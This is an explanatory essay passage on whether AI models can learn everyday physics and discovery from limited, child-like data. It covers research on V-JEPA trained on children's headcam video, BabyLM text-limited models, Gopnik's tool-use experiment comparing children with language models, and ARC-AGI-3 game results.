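Training on the questions raised a small model's score from 26.4 to 89.3 per cent. It scored nearly as well on restaurants and beaches, which it had not seen in training. But when the researchers changed the objects' initial arrangement or appearance without changing the question, it scored only 38.3 per cent. It had probably learned the usual effects of actions more than how those effects depend on the scene. GPT-5.4, without this training, scored 63 per cent after changes of arrangement and 96 per cent after changes of appearance, which supports the view that general improvements matter more than training on specific tasks.

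Fan and colleagues also report gains on 22 of 26 other tests. That total combines models trained separately on different parts of the questions, and the model trained on all the questions improved on only 12 tests. Training on predicted scenes still helped with some tasks that weren't in the training. However, video generators make physical mistakes, and a model trained on their scenes could learn those mistakes.

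### A child's share of data

Children learn from far fewer words than language models do, and what they see looks very different from most online video. If a model learned everyday physics only from recordings of what a child sees and hears, that would show that the right kind of data can make up for having less of it.

Su and colleagues trained V-JEPA on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from cameras that three children wore between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The model scored 50 per cent on IntPhys 2, the same as guessing. A model trained on 128 hours of online instructional videos scored 54 per cent, so a child's point of view gave no visible advantage.

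This is weak evidence against learning from a child's experience, because 472 hours is only about 39 days at 12 waking hours a day. The video also leaves out touch and the child's own decisions to move. Xu and Cai trained the V-JEPA model with the 150 pairs of videos on BabyView, a similar collection of about 868 hours. Training strengthened its response in the right part of the picture but improved its accuracy only modestly.

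BabyLM, a research competition, does something similar with text, limiting models to roughly as many words as a child encounters. Dhole tested two of its standard models, one trained on 10 million words and the other on 100 million. They averaged 52 and 54 per cent over 19 tasks, effectively a tie. The 100-million-word model answered all 11 questions on physical cause and effect correctly, against seven for the other, but it was much worse at working out causal structure.

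Adding pictures has slightly improved models' knowledge of objects. *Augustinian BabyLM* (Bylinina, 2026) gave some words a starting representation based on images of the things they name, then trained the model on about 10 million words of text. This raised the model's score on a test of objects' properties by an average of 1.3 points but had no consistent effect on grammar. On a second test, with questions such as whether a cucumber or a dune is green, the advantage was two to three points. Bylinina couldn't show that the gain came from the words with image-based representations, because those words were also more common. Earlier BabyLM entries that used pictures had mostly failed to beat the standard models.

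A supporter of scaling can accept all this and still reasonably ask why it matters if the goal is a useful system, since developers don't have to limit a model to the amount of data a child gets. That argument is weaker where data is scarce, as with touch or languages with little text online. The comparison with children may also understate how well models learn, because evolution shaped a child's brain before she heard a word.

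### Finding out and passing on

A model trained on recordings from a camera worn by a child cannot choose where to look or what to pick up, as the child could. Su and colleagues suggest that such models may also need data about actions, and Garrido and colleagues raise a similar possibility for learning how objects interact. Developers have begun to add such data. *Physically Viable World Models* (2026) describes a version of V-JEPA 2 for robots that predicts the results of many sequences of actions so that the robot can choose one that brings it closer to its goal.

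In 2023 the psychologist Alison Gopnik, with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, distinguished between passing on knowledge and discovering it. They compared language models to writing, print and libraries, which let people use what others have found out. Discovery requires forming an idea about the world, testing it and changing it when it turns out to be wrong, as children do when they play.

Their experiment tested whether children and models could find new uses for familiar things. For example, someone has to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The ruler is most closely associated with a compass, but the teapot has a round base to trace. Children aged three to seven, adults and five language models answered questions like this, as well as easier ones about which objects usually go together.

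| | Children | Adults | Worst model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose what goes together | 88% | 84% | 59% | 83% |
| Choose what would do the job | 85% | 95% | 8% | 75% |

The models were generally better at the usual associations, as Gopnik's distinction predicts. But the best model was only ten points behind the children on new uses, and all five models are now very old. o1 and GPT-4o later scored higher than people on CoreCognition's tool-use questions, which are related but different.

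The experiment also didn't involve exploration, since nobody handled a teapot. A person or model could answer by combining the facts that teapots have round bases and that people can trace around things. A high score would show flexible use of existing knowledge, which is only part of what Gopnik means by discovery.

ARC-AGI-3 is a closer test of discovery because its games come without instructions. In July 2026, Gopnik's *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* still described abilities that AI lacks. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect score on the games in the set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. That result is strong evidence against the claim that language models can only pass on what people already know. It also supports scaling in a broad sense, since the model is still a language model. However, its developers also added reinforcement learning and ways to preserve its reasoning between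 moves.

The games are far simpler than the world a child explores. Playing them also doesn't change the network itself, so the model loses its discoveries without its notes and the record of its reasoning. A child who discovers that she can use a teapot to draw circles can still do it the next week without notes.
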